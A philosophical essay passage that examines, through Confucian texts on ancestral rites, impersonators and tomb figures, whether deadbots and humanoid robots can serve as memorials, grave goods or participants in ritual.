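The comparison with the impersonator works well for comfort but less well for endings. In the ceremony Xunzi describes, the impersonator's visit ends and the host weeps, so the loss is part of the rite, whereas a chatbot on a phone stays available. Feng interviewed Sun Kai, a technology executive whose mother died suddenly in 2018, for the American broadcaster NPR. Sun talks to an AI version of her every day and says he sees her as his real mother.

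Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, describes a different Mr Sun, who made an AI version of his dead father for his 91-year-old grandmother. She hadn't heard of her son's death, and hearing his voice on the telephone let her go on believing that he was in Beijing for treatment, so she never had the chance to mourn. The motive was kind, but Xunzi called it the greatest disgrace to bury someone and then carry on as though there had been no funeral, and Elder rejects chatbots that let people do this.

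### Wang's sacrifice robot

Wang thinks Elder was right to notice the impersonator but wrong to leave out the spirits. Without them, he argues, Elder's version of the rite is only acting. Either the worshippers take the actor for the dead person, in which case he has usurped that person's identity, or they don't, and the ceremony is a hypocritical show.

The charge of hypocrisy seems mistaken. A hypocrite pretends to have feelings he lacks, whereas Xunzi's host really is grieving, and everybody knows who is in the chair. *A prolonged journey* describes Chinese families who speak to memorial portraits, telling them about their sorrow and the family's news. They can mean what they say without believing that the portrait is their grandfather. Elder can therefore keep Xunzi's "as if" and avoid both halves of the dilemma.

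The danger of confusing a likeness with the person it represents is real and much older than computers. Wanli Cheng retells the story of Ding Lan, who lost his parents when he was young, carved wooden figures of them and waited on the figures as if they were alive. When a neighbour's wife asked to borrow something, Ding's wife consulted the figures, decided that they looked displeased and refused. The neighbour got drunk and hit the figures on the head with a stick, so Ding killed him with a sword. In the story the figures weep at Ding's arrest and the authorities honour him for his devotion, but modern readers are more likely to feel that he killed a man over two pieces of wood.

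Wang wants to prevent this kind of confusion by limiting deadbots to funeral and sacrificial rites. He calls a deadbot restricted in this way a sacrifice robot. It would portray the dead person, as an impersonator did. Since spirits have no single support, it could also carry the ancestor's spirit, as a tablet does. He expects it to bring a third great change in the rites by reviving the impersonator in a new form. He thinks it would combine the impersonator's responsiveness with a tablet's durability and a portrait's likeness.

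Wang limits where and when the robot should be used. He would place it in an ancestral hall, beside the traditional tablets as an "AI tablet", or in an online version of the hall. The family should use it on ritual occasions, such as the stages of a funeral and the seasonal sacrifices. He cites the warning in the *Book of Rites* that sacrificing too often makes people weary and irreverent, while sacrificing too seldom makes them forget. Sun Kai's daily conversations would break this rule. The old practice at the temple gate gives Wang some support, since even a human impersonator counted fully as the ancestor only inside the temple.

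These limits also protect the dignity of the dead. A portrait shows a grandfather in his best robe, but a deadbot with access to his messages might repeat his private complaints about relatives. Wang worries that such realism encourages familiarity without respect and conflicts with the custom of overlooking a dead person's faults.

One of his practical suggestions undermines much of this. He proposes software with a core of set rites and an extension that lets users choose how and how often they interact with the robot. An aunt who chose daily interaction would then be in the same position as Sun Kai.

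Wang also rejects proposals to treat deadbots as temporary aids, because switching one off would feel like a second death. But families who followed the *Family Rituals* retired and buried their tablets on a regular schedule without regarding this as a death. Unlike a deadbot, a chestnut tablet needs no software updates and does not depend on its maker staying in business.

A harder problem comes from the passage on which Wang bases his account of the impersonator. He quotes the Cheng brothers as saying that the soul disperses at death, so without an impersonator it does not partake of the sacrifice, and without a tablet it has nothing to rest on. In the rest of the passage, they explain that the soul looks for its own kind, that human beings are of one kind and members of a family are closer still, and that the host and the impersonator both purify themselves and meet in sincerity. A robot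 isn't kin, and no one knows how it could be sincere. The passage therefore gives Wang a reason to think a robot might serve as a tablet, but also a reason against using one as an impersonator.

The robot also cannot eat or drink, though it could lift the cup and put it down again. Wang mentions the ancient belief that when the impersonator has drunk and eaten his fill, so have the spirits.

Wang is willing to call deadbots "digital ghosts", but he objects to letting them take the place of real spirits, because a spirit continues the dead person's own soul, while a program copies his data. Even if he is right and grandfather's spirit does settle on the robot during the sacrifice, the software still makes up the remark about the swimming, and the child will think that grandfather said it. By Wang's own standard this is a usurpation, even though it happens inside the hall at the proper time.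 The family could restrict the robot to a set blessing, but it would then be close to an ancestral tablet that plays sound.

Wang admits that his case presupposes the Confucian belief in spirits, which modern readers may not share. Even without that belief, he says, people should confine deadbots to rites, because deadbots used elsewhere will confuse family relationships. This fallback is reasonable, but it leaves him close to Elder's position, because the machine then helps the living to grieve within limits that other people help to set.

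### When the machine does the remembering

Sparrow and Zhang consider a tablet computer that runs a deadbot in the shrine, in place of the photograph or the wooden tablet, and a virtual shrine that relatives visit online. They don't think Confucians can reject either simply for being technology, because candles, shrines and photographs are also aids to devotion, and an argument against all such aids would rule out ritual too.

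Their main objection is that a deadbot automates remembering. A photograph prompts a daughter to recall her father, but a deadbot reproduces his laugh and his stories for her. If the rite's value comes from the effort of remembering, the machine may weaken the filial piety that the rite is meant to develop. The *Book of Rites* supports this objection. Its chapter on the meaning of sacrifices says that those who fast beforehand spend the days thinking about where the dead person sat, how he smiled and talked, what he wanted and what he enjoyed, and that after three days they see him.

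Wang's limits don't resolve this objection, because the automation happens during the sacrifice itself, even if the family holds only one a year. The problem is similar to having a robot present the wine because nobody wanted to get up early, but here the family is delegating its grief.

The objection also reverses Wang's ranking of the supports, because a support that does less leaves more for the family to do. The human impersonator mostly sat still and ate, so his relatives had to supply the memories, and they must supply everything when the support is a tablet with only a name on it.

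Sparrow and Zhang add that a deadbot would usually draw on a person's online activity and would fix that person at one time of life. The deadbot of a grandfather who began sending messages at seventy would always be seventy, and his children might gradually forget the man of forty who taught them to ride a bicycle. Sparrow and Zhang also worry that in a world full of invented digital characters, an ancestor would start to seem like one of them.

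A virtual shrine would spare relatives the journey, although one purpose of the rite is to bring them together. The robot in the hall serves that purpose better because people have to come to see it. But mourners may confide in it as they would in their grandfather and forget that its manufacturer could be listening, or could use his voice to sell them things.

The argument about memory is the strongest of these, but it applies best to people who remember the dead man. The youngest child's children will never have met him, so they will have no memories for a deadbot to displace. For them, Elder's idea of showing somebody what it was like to talk to grandfather is appealing, if an adult is there to say when the deadbot misrepresents him.

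In *What might Confucius say?*, Jecker, Nie and Ho (2026) extend the discussion to hospitals, where AI doubles could represent patients who are dying, in a coma or have just died. The doubles are meant to support relatives and the people who make decisions for the patient. In one case, the double of a comatose patient predicts which treatment he would prefer. Jecker, Nie and Ho propose ethical benchmarks, recommend proceeding with caution and call for more research on the benefits and risks in different cultures.

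Ancestral tablets, portraits and impersonators are of little use as models for most of these patients, because a man in a coma is not an ancestor. His family still owe him the care due to a living parent. Impersonators gave blessings and were not asked to make decisions about life support. A mistake by the double could kill the patient, which is far worse than honouring an inaccurate portrait.

### Tablet or impersonator

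If Elder's use of Xunzi is right, the robot in the chair is a digital impersonator only in the sense that it gives the family somebody to address. It has none of the grandson's obligations. He would have had to sit still, return people's bows and give the blessing, and he could have let his relatives down by giggling. If the robot breaks down during the blessing, it needs repair, but it hasn't failed in a duty to them.

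Duties can't be the whole difference between a robot and a human impersonator, though, because a baby held in someone's arms during the rite had none that he could carry out. A robot would be better than the baby at nearly everything an impersonator did, except eating. But the baby was already a member of the family, and they had to feed him and keep him warm whether or not he ever impersonated his grandfather. Serving as an impersonator doesn't give the robot that kind of claim on the family. If it has one, the claim must come from some fact about the robot itself.

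Wang describes the robot as both an impersonator and a tablet, but his arguments support only the tablet, and only for people who believe that a spirit comes. The same is true of Zhu Xi's view, because the sincerity that reaches the ancestor is the descendants' own. Relatives who accept this should treat the robot with great respect for grandfather's sake, as they would a tablet. Sparrow and Zhang see the robot as a new kind of memorial, with the drawback that it does too much. Without the belief in spirits, the robot the aunt has paid for is also best described as a memorial, in this case a portrait that can reply.

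Under the instructions in the *Family Rituals* for a fire, flood or robbery, a family should save the shrine first, moving the tablets and the ancestors' writings, then the sacrificial implements, and then the household's property. The family would have to decide when to save the robot. If Wang is right, they would save it with the tablets. Elder might put it with the photograph albums, and the grandson would save it after the silver. The grandson himself would not be on the list, even if he had been sitting as the impersonator when the fire started, because he would be helping to carry things out.

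## Tomb figures and other grave goods

Suppose the grandmother had a humanoid of her own, which fetched her tea and steadied her on the stairs. When she dies, the aunt wants to bury it with her, because she can't bear to think of her mother alone. The grandson doesn't mind, since families bury people with their wristwatches. Early Confucians had strict rules about what may go into a grave, and the aunt's plan breaks at least one of them.

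Most of these views come from the *Tan Gong* 檀弓, a two-part chapter of the *Book of Rites* made up largely of brief stories and arguments about funerals.

### Pipes that are out of tune

In Chinese Text Project's *Tan Gong I*, Confucius says that it would be inhumane to treat the dead as simply dead and unwise to treat them as alive. So the family fills the grave with things that look like household goods but don't work. Nobody could wash in the earthenware basins. The lutes are strung but unevenly tuned, the pipes are complete but don't harmonise, and the bells and chime stones have no frames to hang from. People called these goods spirit vessels (*mingqi* 明器, literally "bright vessels") because they were treating the dead as spirits. Xunzi gives a similar list and adds that mourners bury the carriage but send the horses home.

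Ziyou, the disciple who defended rites that deliberately arouse feeling, says in the Chinese Text Project's *Tan Gong II* that a corpse disgusts people, and that they turn away from it because it can no longer do anything. That is why they wrap it in a shroud, hang curtains around the coffin and set out food before and after the burial. Ziyou admits that nobody has ever seen the dead eat the food, but he thinks the custom has lasted because it keeps people from abandoning their dead.

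Duke Xiang of Song, who died in 637 BCE, made the opposite mistake when he buried his wife with a hundred jars of vinegar and pickles. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, complained that the duke had filled the jars even though they were called spirit vessels.

Zengzi also argued with Zhong Xian, who thought the earlier dynasties used grave goods to teach the public about the dead. Zhong Xian said the Xia buried spirit vessels to show that the dead have no awareness, the Shang buried sacrificial implements, which can be used, to show that they do, and the Zhou buried both because they weren't sure. Zengzi replied that spirit vessels are for ghosts and sacrificial implements are for people, and asked why the ancients would have treated their own parents as dead.

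Zengzi's answer fits Confucius's remark better. If the goods were meant to show that the dead know nothing, burying them would treat the dead as simply dead, which Confucius calls inhumane. A daughter can give her dead mother an untuned lute without having to decide whether her mother can hear it.

Wang Juan (2015), in *明器与冥器*, argues that straw figures and spirit vessels expressed a fairly rational native view of death as a natural event up to the Tang dynasty. In Wang's account, people from the Song dynasty onward buried "netherworld vessels" (*mingqi* 冥器, which sounds the same in Mandarin as the term for spirit vessels), which expressed a belief in souls that survive. The general trend may be right, but the division is too neat. Duke Xiang's wife was buried with a hundred full jars some sixteen centuries before the Song dynasty, which suggests that someone in his household already believed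 she would eat after death.

The grandmother's humanoid, with a charged battery, resembles one of the duke's full jars. If the aunt had the motors disabled, it would be complete but unusable, as a spirit vessel should be. But it would still look like a person, and the *Tan Gong* contains a separate warning about that.

### Straw and wood

People had long buried clay carriages and straw figures (*chuling* 芻靈), and the *Tan Gong* classes both as spirit vessels. Confucius called the makers of straw figures good but the makers of tomb figures (*yong* 俑) inhumane, and the passage then raises the concern that tomb figures might lead to the use of living people.

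Straw figures and *yong* both represented attendants for the dead, so Confucius can't have objected to every human likeness in a grave. Commentators explained the difference by how lifelike the figures were. The Kangxi dictionary of 1716, in an entry reproduced by Taotao Project, quotes a note on the passage that describes a straw figure as a bundle of grass roughly in the shape of a person, and a *yong* as a figure that looked entirely human, had a mechanism that set it moving and could leap. Legge, in *Text of Confucianism Part 01*, accordingly translated *yong* as "(wooden) automaton".

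If the note is accurate, Confucius condemned something quite close to a humanoid robot. But the evidence for moving figures is late. Zheng Xuan, who already mentioned faces and mechanisms, lived about six centuries after Confucius. The leaping may also come partly from a pun, because a word for "leap" (踊) sounds the same as *yong* and shares part of its character. The same dictionary entry preserves an older definition of the character, "pain", that is unrelated to machinery.

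In the *Tan Gong*, Confucius gives almost the same warning about vessels just before he turns to figures. He says that if people gave the dead the vessels of the living, they would risk going on to bury the living with the dead. The chapter doesn't explain how one would lead to the other. Presumably, a jar of real pickles is only useful to someone who eats, and someone who eats will want a cook. A lifelike wooden cook is a step further in the same direction. Confucius is worried about what mourners will do next, and he doesn't suggest that a tomb figure has a mind any more than a pickle jar does.

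He had reason to worry, since two stories describe men willing to treat women as goods for a funeral. In a story from *The Li Ki*, Legge's translation of the *Book of Rites*, a dying man orders a large coffin so that his two concubines can lie on either side of him. After his death, his son refuses to kill them and says that burying the living with the dead is contrary to ritual. In another story from the *Tan Gong*, a man wants to pay for his mother's funeral by selling his father's concubines. His brother Ziliu asks how they could sell other men's mothers to bury their own, and the plan fails. Xunzi called it villainy to kill the living to send off the dead.

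### Mencius and the first maker of figures

The best-known version of Confucius's objection appears in *Mencius* 1A4, in a conversation about hunger. King Hui of Liang, who ruled one of the great states of the fourth century BCE, asks Mencius for instruction. Mencius gets him to agree that killing a man with a club is no different from killing him with a sword, and that killing him with a sword is no different from killing him with bad government. Mencius then points out that the king's kitchens hold fat meat and his stables fat horses, while his people look starved and corpses lie in the countryside. He accuses the king of leading animals to eat people.

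In *Mencius*, as translated by Eno (2016), Mencius quotes Confucius as hoping that whoever first made figures to bury with the dead will have no descendants. This was a terrible curse for people who depended on their descendants for sacrifices. Mencius explains that Confucius said this because the figures "were made in the image of people and so used". He then asks what Confucius would have said about a ruler who led people to starve.

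Zhao Qi (108–201 CE), whose commentary on the *Mencius* is the oldest to survive, thought that Confucius cursed the inventor of the figures because they led people to bury human beings. This agrees with the question in the *Tan Gong*. Eno's note similarly suggests that in this passage the figures are an early sign of a willingness to sacrifice life for a better death, although people usually see them as a humane replacement for human victims.

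In his own explanation, Mencius objects that people made something in the human image and used it for burial, and he mentions no consequences. On that reading, a lord who orders wooden servants for his grave already regards servants as belongings he can take with him. He would be showing contempt for them even if no living servant were harmed.

Mencius's argument with the king works whether Confucius cursed the inventor of tomb figures because they might lead to deaths or because the wooden figures insulted people. Either way, Confucius would have been far harsher on a king whose people were actually dying. But Mencius's wording favours the second reading, that the figures showed contempt for people. This reading also suits Mencius's purpose better than a prediction about burial customs, because he was trying to shame the king for ranking people below horses.

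The *Tan Gong* may not be independent evidence that Confucius held such a view. Zhu Xi used it to explain *Mencius* 1A4, but Kitamura (1977), in *孟子の作俑について*, argues that the *Tan Gong* itself strongly reflects Mencius's position, so Zhu Xi was using Mencius's own view to explain Mencius. If Kitamura is right, the two passages amount to a single piece of evidence, which dates from Mencius's time or later.

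### What archaeologists have found

*Human Sacrifice during the Shang and Zhou Dynasties* rejects Zhao Qi's account as history because human sacrifice was already very common under the Shang and gradually declined in the Western Zhou (about 1045–771 BCE). Archaeological evidence shows that the practice continued in Confucius's time in Qi and in his own state of Lu. Wooden figures therefore can't have given people the idea. The curse is also puzzling because burying a figure is kinder than burying a servant.

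The alternative explanation, that people grew more humane and replaced the victims with figures, also has problems. *Reflection of the Things Found in the Tombs*, a student's post for a history course, summarises a 2015 article by Armin Selbitschka on the origins of tomb figurines. According to the post, Selbitschka points out that human sacrifice and figurines overlapped for nearly a thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with a rather sudden replacement for moral reasons. This report is second-hand, but we would expect such an overlap if people in Lu were still burying victims in Confucius's day.

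The overlap also allows a more modest version of the danger argument. The *Tan Gong* raises a risk, which Zhao Qi turned into a story about origins. While some families near Confucius were still killing attendants for the grave, a very lifelike figure could have helped to keep it respectable to believe that a great man needs attendants there. That would be a good reason to prefer straw. The graves don't show whether the figures had this effect, and the figures could equally have given a reluctant son something to bury in place of the concubines.

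Later families mostly ignored the warning. The University of New Mexico's *Mingqi, A Type of Tomb Offering* shows a sow, a grain mill and a female attendant from Han dynasty graves, along with a Tang camel and a musician on horseback. The title classes both the attendant and the mill as *mingqi*, whereas the *Tan Gong* approved of unusable utensils but condemned lifelike human figures.

### Humanoids above ground

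The World of Chinese has compared *yong* with humanoid robots in discussing vocabulary, without addressing whether Confucius's objection applies to robots. Elder's Confucian writing on robot ethics discusses funerals at length but doesn't mention tomb figures. Applying the objection to robots is therefore an inference from the old texts.

The disabled humanoid in the aunt's plan would be a human likeness that the family buries to attend a dead woman, so it would be a tomb figure in every respect that concerned Confucius. The aunt does not want to bury a living carer, and there is little danger of that happening in her town. But if Mencius was right about contempt, she should still ask herself whether she is sending her mother a companion or a servant.

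Most humanoids will never be used in burials, and the two readings have different implications for them. The danger argument becomes the claim that people who get used to ordering a lifelike machine about will treat human helpers worse. Researchers could test this by comparing how people treat cleaners and carers before and after their household gets a humanoid. The burial record gives reason not to assume the result, since lifelike figures and human sacrifice coexisted for centuries and neither quickly replaced the other.

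Taken literally, Mencius's words about things made in the human image "and so used" would condemn every household humanoid, and shop mannequins too. The objection needs to depend on the kind of use. Burying a living attendant is murder, so a figure made to be buried as an attendant represents somebody whose life is at another person's disposal. Serving wine, by contrast, is something the grandson does himself, so a machine that does it in human form insults nobody.

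Engineers crash cars into walls with human-shaped dummies inside. Doing this to passengers would be an atrocity, but the engineers do it to save passengers' lives. Mencius's criticism must therefore also depend on what the makers think of the people the figure represents. By this standard, a company that sold lifelike humanoids for customers to beat for fun would deserve the criticism, whether or not the machines felt anything. The philosophers Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, who want to give robots a place in rites, are also concerned about how people treat humanlike machines.

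The ordinary humanoid robot is a harder case. It works day and night, can't leave, and goes to a dealer when a better model appears. Treating a person this way would be slavery. Nobody objects to treating a washing machine this way, so on Mencius's view the problem would be the robot's human face and figure. Confucius's approval of straw figures suggests giving a household robot hands to carry things and perhaps legs for the stairs, but not a lifelike face.

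Robots differ most from tomb figures in visibility. A speaker in the *Tan Gong* explains burial (*zang* 葬) as hiding (*cang* 藏), because people want the body out of sight. Mourners saw a tomb figure for a few days before burying it, whereas a family sees its robot every day. If people learn anything about how to treat one another from human likenesses, they have far more time to learn it from robots. Robots also do useful work, while a wooden groom spared no living groom any labour. A humanoid might take over lifting that would have injured a nurse's back. That is a strong reason to build one, and Confucius never had to weigh such a benefit against concerns about human likeness.

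The youngest child asks whether the robot will be frightened in the dark. Neither Mencius nor the *Tan Gong* discusses what a figure might feel, so neither helps with her question. If some future robot could be frightened, burying it would be wrong because of its fear, whether or not it resembled a person.

### Something that resembles a person

Loi takes the Chinese word for robot to name a resemblance, and thinks that Confucian writers on AI have been using the wrong comparison. They usually rely on the distinction between human beings and animals (*ren qin zhi bian* 人禽之辨), which in the *Mencius* is based on moral capacities. This leads them to judge the robot morally before describing it. Loi prefers the distinction between human beings and things (*ren wu zhi bian* 人物之辨), and goes back to how early Confucians sorted and named things. Loi thinks that Confucius's way of naming combined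 moral guidance with objective facts, while Zengzi, Mencius and Xunzi put human beings at the centre from the start.

Tomb figures are a useful test of Loi's approach, though applying it to them is an inference. The character for *yong* contains the component for "person", just as the Chinese word for robot contains the word for "person", but nobody concludes from this that a wooden groom is a man. A description following Loi's approach would begin with the figure's wood, its face and its place in the grave. It would also record how closely the figure resembles a person, because that resemblance distinguishes *yong* from straw figures. But the description wouldn't explain why the resemblance should trouble anyone. Explaining that requires Mencius's view of how people should treat one another, even though that view is human-centred.

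The corpse is another human likeness at a funeral. Elder (2020), in *How could you even ask that?*, uses it to develop a position between two views of robots. One is that a robot deserves moral consideration only if it has an inner life, such as consciousness or the capacity to feel, and the other is that its effect on human beings is enough. Elder finds both incomplete and draws on an article by the philosopher Amy Olberding about Xunzi's defence of funerals. Olberding writes that the corpse is "at once thing and person". The family has to dispose of it, but they also see in it someone they long to keep.

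On Olberding's reading, Xunzi explains funerals much as Ziyou does, saying that the rites hide the body's decay so that disgust can't destroy affection. Elder argues that a humanoid robot also draws a social response from people who know that nobody is there, and that it can be good to let oneself respond. Elder concludes that, just as it is wrong to mutilate a corpse even though it feels no pain, people can have reason not to abuse a robot that feels nothing, because their conduct shapes their own dispositions and influences anyone watching.

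A family has a duty to a grandmother's corpse because it was once her, but her humanoid robot was never anyone and resembles people only in general, unless someone has made it into a deadbot. A vandal who damaged her body would wrong her, or at least her children, while one who damaged her robot would wrong only its owners. Elder's argument about dispositions still holds, because it depends on how people respond to the likeness and not on whose likeness it is. However, it supports a weaker duty than the one people owe to the dead, and the strength of that duty depends on whether the way people treat robots affects how they treat each other.

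Likeness may not be the main source of the attachment. Elder gives the example of funerals that some American soldiers have held for robots that detected bombs or carried loads. Few of these machines look much like people. The soldiers were grateful for what the robots had done, and Elder thinks the ceremonies let them express that gratitude while keeping it within limits. The grandmother's family could hold a similar ceremony for her humanoid and then give it to a neighbour who has trouble with stairs.

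Elder adds that the respect can't be a mere exercise. Someone who is polite to a robot only to practise being polite to people is treating it as a tool, and so isn't practising the right attitude. People should therefore treat the robot as worth caring about while remembering what it lacks. This is difficult, and the makers of spirit vessels helped by building the reminder into the object. They left the lute untuned, so that anyone who picked it up could hear that it wasn't for playing. Manufacturers of companion robots, by contrast, generally try to make users forget what the robot lacks.

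## Whether a robot can take part in a rite

In 2023 the philosophers Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler proposed that robots could be rites-bearers, meaning agents that observe rites and therefore have the obligations that go with their roles. The term plays on "rights-bearer", because they offer the idea as an alternative to robot rights. Their argument supports the youngest child, who included the robot when she counted who had come to the sacrifice.

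### Obligations without rights

Kim and Strudler begin with a Boston Dynamics video in which employees kick the company's humanoid robot, Atlas, hit it with a hockey stick and push it with a heavy ball. Writers who think such treatment might be wrong often ask whether robots should have rights. Kim and Strudler accept that a robot can have moral status, but they think that rights turn partners into adversaries. If a woman asks her husband to wash the dishes and he replies that he has a right not to, he may be correct, but he is talking to her as he would to a stranger.

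Kim and Strudler define a rite as a sequence of connected acts, usually by more than one agent, that together have symbolic meaning. Through these acts, the agents recognise the value of what they are doing together and adopt an attitude towards each other. One example is a handshake, which Kim and Strudler take from Fingarette. They also take from him the view that the disciple whom Confucius called a sacrificial vessel had worth because of his part in ritual. They add the example of a ballet. Its beauty belongs to the whole piece and appears only when all the dancers perform their parts, so a dancer who gets her steps wrong can expect the others to correct her.

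The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people need rights to live with dignity, because rights give the victim of a wrong a special standing to complain. Suppose Vik humiliates his colleague Matt for no reason. A bystander can blame Vik, but Matt can blame him in a way the bystander can't. Kim and Strudler reply with a basketball example from the philosopher Craig Ihara. A point guard fails to pass to the centre, who is unmarked under the basket. The centre can complain, but so can everyone else on the team, and nobody has to say that the centre had a right to the ball.

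Kim and Strudler's model works better for a basketball team than for an office. When the guard wastes a chance, the whole team loses it, whereas Vik humiliated only Matt. If their colleagues accepted an apology on Matt's behalf, they would be missing something, and it is hard to explain what that is without giving Matt a special claim. Kim and Strudler partly allow for this, saying that their model suits communities that resemble teams, such as families, and that people elsewhere should fall back on individual rights.

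Kim and Strudler then apply the model to a researcher who is rehearsing with Atlas for a disaster at a nuclear plant. If she recklessly endangers the robot, she fails in her role and harms the project, but she doesn't violate a right of Atlas's. She may kick it to test its balance, but kicking it for fun would corrupt her character. They also ask what a good life for Atlas would be, and answer that for now any idea of a good life for it must depend on human purposes. Since Atlas exists to extend human abilities, being kicked in a test is consistent with its good life.

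What the example shows about the researcher would still be true if Atlas were a telescope, since an astronomer who carelessly drops the mirror also lets her colleagues down. But Kim and Strudler claim that Atlas has role obligations too. If Atlas drops a valve during the rehearsal, the engineers will look for a faulty sensor, and it would be odd to tell the robot that it should have tried harder. People can meet their obligations or neglect them, so to show that Atlas has obligations, Kim and Strudler need to explain how a robot could do either.

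### A robot that reasons as people do

Kim and Strudler saw no reason to think that the robots of 2023 had the mental and emotional capacities that Confucian rites require. They expected technology to produce something close enough, and they relied mainly on functionalism, a common view in the philosophy of mind. A functionalist identifies a mental state by its causes, its effects on other mental states and the behaviour it leads to. Fear of a dog, for example, is the state that a growling dog produces and that makes someone think about escape and cross the road. It doesn't matter whether the state is in a brain or a computer. If a robot drew the same inferences from events as people do and acted on them in the same way, a functionalist would have no reason to exclude it from a rite.

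If functionalism is true, this argument is sound, but its standard is higher than it may seem. Reverence for a grandfather makes a grandson lower his voice in the hall. It also makes him ashamed of arriving late, reluctant to sell the old man's watch, and likely to think of him when nobody has mentioned him. A robot that bows on cue reproduces only one effect of reverence. To find out whether it has a state that functions as reverence, the family would have to see how it behaves on ordinary days, but on those days the robot in the hall is kept under a cloth.

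Kim and Strudler thought that role obligations are general rules, so robots would not become rites-bearers until engineers built "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. That requirement now looks too strict, because language models, which are neural networks that learn mostly from text, can explain what a younger brother owes an elder one or recognize that somebody at dinner has insulted a guest. They are much closer to the functionalist's standard than Atlas was. But a model may describe reverence accurately because it was trained on thousands of descriptions of it, so its answers don't show that it has a lasting attitude towards anyone.

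### Mountains in Japan

Many philosophers reject functionalism because they think conscious experience is more than a set of causes and effects. Kim and Strudler offer these philosophers a more tentative argument. They write that people in Japan respect mountains, consider it wrong to develop them commercially, and try to preserve them for their own sake. If a mountain can have sacred status without being conscious, a robot might have it too. Kim and Strudler conclude that people could treat robots as having the elevated status needed to take part in a rite.

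The mountain example instead suggests that a robot could be an object of respect with no part to perform. Pilgrims climb a mountain or pray towards it, but nobody expects it to bow. This is roughly the standing the aunt wants for the robot, and she can already get it by comparing the robot to a sacrificial dish.

In *Analects* 3.6, the head of the Ji family planned to sacrifice to Mount Tai, which was a ruler's privilege, though he was only a minister. Confucius asked his disciple Ran You, who worked for the family, whether he could prevent it. When Ran You said he couldn't, Confucius asked whether people thought Mount Tai knew less than Lin Fang, a man who had once asked him about the root of ritual. He seems to mean that the mountain, or its spirit, would know better than to accept an improper offering. On this reading, Mount Tai understands more than Kim and Strudler need their mountains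 to understand, but it still only receives the sacrifice. The Ji family would perform it, and Ran You was the one who should have objected.

Kim and Strudler also argue that because we make robots in our own image, we degrade ourselves if we don't treat them respectfully, as creatures that can take part in rites. A critic might reply that consciousness is the essential part of our image and that robots lack it. Kim and Strudler answer that resemblance is a matter of degree. They draw an analogy, which they call dangerous, to the belief that God made human beings in His image and cares about them, although they resemble Him very little.

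The argument is a good reason to be courteous to humanlike machines, but courtesy doesn't require giving them a part in a rite. A family can be polite to the man who delivers the wine without asking him to bow to their grandfather. Confucius's objection to tomb figures, as Mencius explained it, also started from their human likeness, but he condemned making them for burial.

Critics may also compare an unfeeling robot to the "village worthy" of *Analects* 17.13, whom Confucius calls the thief of virtue because he only looks good. Kim and Strudler reply that the village worthy's fault is hypocrisy, since he pretends to have feelings that he lacks, and robots needn't pretend. This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, and it suggests that manufacturers shouldn't make a robot sound grief-stricken at funerals. But it doesn't show that the robot has the reverence that the village worthy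 was faking.

### "As if present"

*Analects* 3.12 says that Confucius sacrificed to his ancestors and to the spirits as if they were present. It then quotes him as saying that if he does not take part in the sacrifice, it is as if he had not sacrificed. Bao Xian explained that Confucius sometimes had someone else perform the rite when he was away or ill, and that this was the same as not sacrificing because he couldn't bring his own reverence to it. Zhu Xi gave a milder reading, in which the sacrifice had taken place but Confucius felt that something was missing. Some readers punctuate the line differently, so that Confucius disapproves of people who sacrifice as if they were not sacrificing.

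On any of these readings, "as if present" describes the ancestors and spirits. A worshipper may be unsure whether anyone receives the wine, but he himself is there and has to mean what he is doing. If a robot made the offering, the family would instead have to act as if the celebrant were reverent.

In *Analects* 3.26 Confucius lists high office without generosity, ritual without reverence, and mourning without grief, and asks how he could bear to watch. He was thinking of people who ought to have felt something and didn't. A robot that feels nothing is not failing in this way, so he need not have objected to one that carried a tray at a funeral where the relatives grieved. But if only robots bowed, the ritual would be without reverence, and he would presumably have objected.

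*Analects* 3.3 looks like a stricter test. Confucius asks what a person without humaneness has to do with ritual or music. In the two passages before it, he condemns ministers' families for using royal ceremonies, such as having eight rows of dancers perform in a family's courtyard, so he probably had powerful people in mind. He refused to call even his able disciples humane, yet they performed rites all the time, so he can't have meant that only the fully humane may take part. A more plausible requirement is some beginning of humaneness, which Mencius thought everyone had because everyone feels compassion. The youngest child meets this requirement, but a robot without any concern for others would not, however well it knew the steps.

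In *Analects* 17.11, Confucius complains about people who confuse a rite with its equipment, asking whether ritual means no more than jade and silk, and music no more than bells and drums. People could easily make the same mistake with an expensive humanoid robot by the altar. When Lin Fang asked about the root of ritual (3.4), Confucius told him that in mourning it is better to grieve than to perform everything smoothly, which is what a robot does best.

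None of these passages says that reverence has to be a conscious feeling, and the *Analects* has no theory of consciousness. A functionalist could therefore accept all of them and still hope to find reverence in a future machine. The passages are harder to reconcile with the argument from mountains, which is meant to include the robot without showing that it has any reverence.

### What a bow does for the person who bows

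Rites may also have effects that don't depend on the private feelings of everyone present. Wong describes a communicative, a formative and an aesthetic function. People use rites to express respect and care in ways their community will understand. Repeating them restrains desires that are too strong and develops ethical feelings that are too weak, as Xunzi argued. Graceful manners also make other people more agreeable to deal with, which helps prevent quarrels.

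A well-built robot could clearly contribute to the grace of a ceremony, and it might also communicate something. Wong accepts an argument by Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley that a robot doesn't need mental states to take part in a caring relationship, because how the carer behaves is what matters in a place of care. They point out that nurses under stress sometimes keep up a caring manner without feeling it. Wong adds that the robot's gestures must fit the community's own rituals of care, and that the recipients must regard them as care.

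The comparison with nurses is less favourable to robots than it appears. A nurse who forces a smile at the end of a long shift does it for the patient, which is itself a kind of care. If a robot's bow expresses respect, it is probably the respect of whoever set the robot to bow, just as a wreath expresses the sympathy of the person who sent it.

The hardest function of a rite for a robot to serve is shaping the people who perform it. Liu Junbing, a music student who danced at the September 2026 rite for Confucius in Qufu, told 张 and 翟 that performing the ancient dance had helped him understand the order and respect in Chinese ritual. If humanoid robots had replaced the sixty-four dancers, they might have kept better time, but Liu would not have gained that understanding from dancing.

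Wong develops this worry in *Rituals and Machines* (2019), using the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling". Nurses learn the skill of caring by looking after patients, so if robots do most of the caring, people may never learn it. Vallor's solution is to give robots only the tasks that overburden carers, so that nurses have more time for their patients. Wong agrees, but he thinks the loss would go beyond individual skills, because a community's rituals of care make certain acts count as caring. When people stop performing those rituals, the acts lose their meaning. He concludes that robots should only help people perform a ritual, and should not take over the responsibilities central to it.

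He also suggests that technology could make people more attentive to manners. One of his examples is the designer Kristina Niedderer's idea of a mobile phone that shouts back at anyone who talks into it too loudly in public. By the same reasoning, the family's robot might cough as a reminder when a nephew starts texting during the libation.

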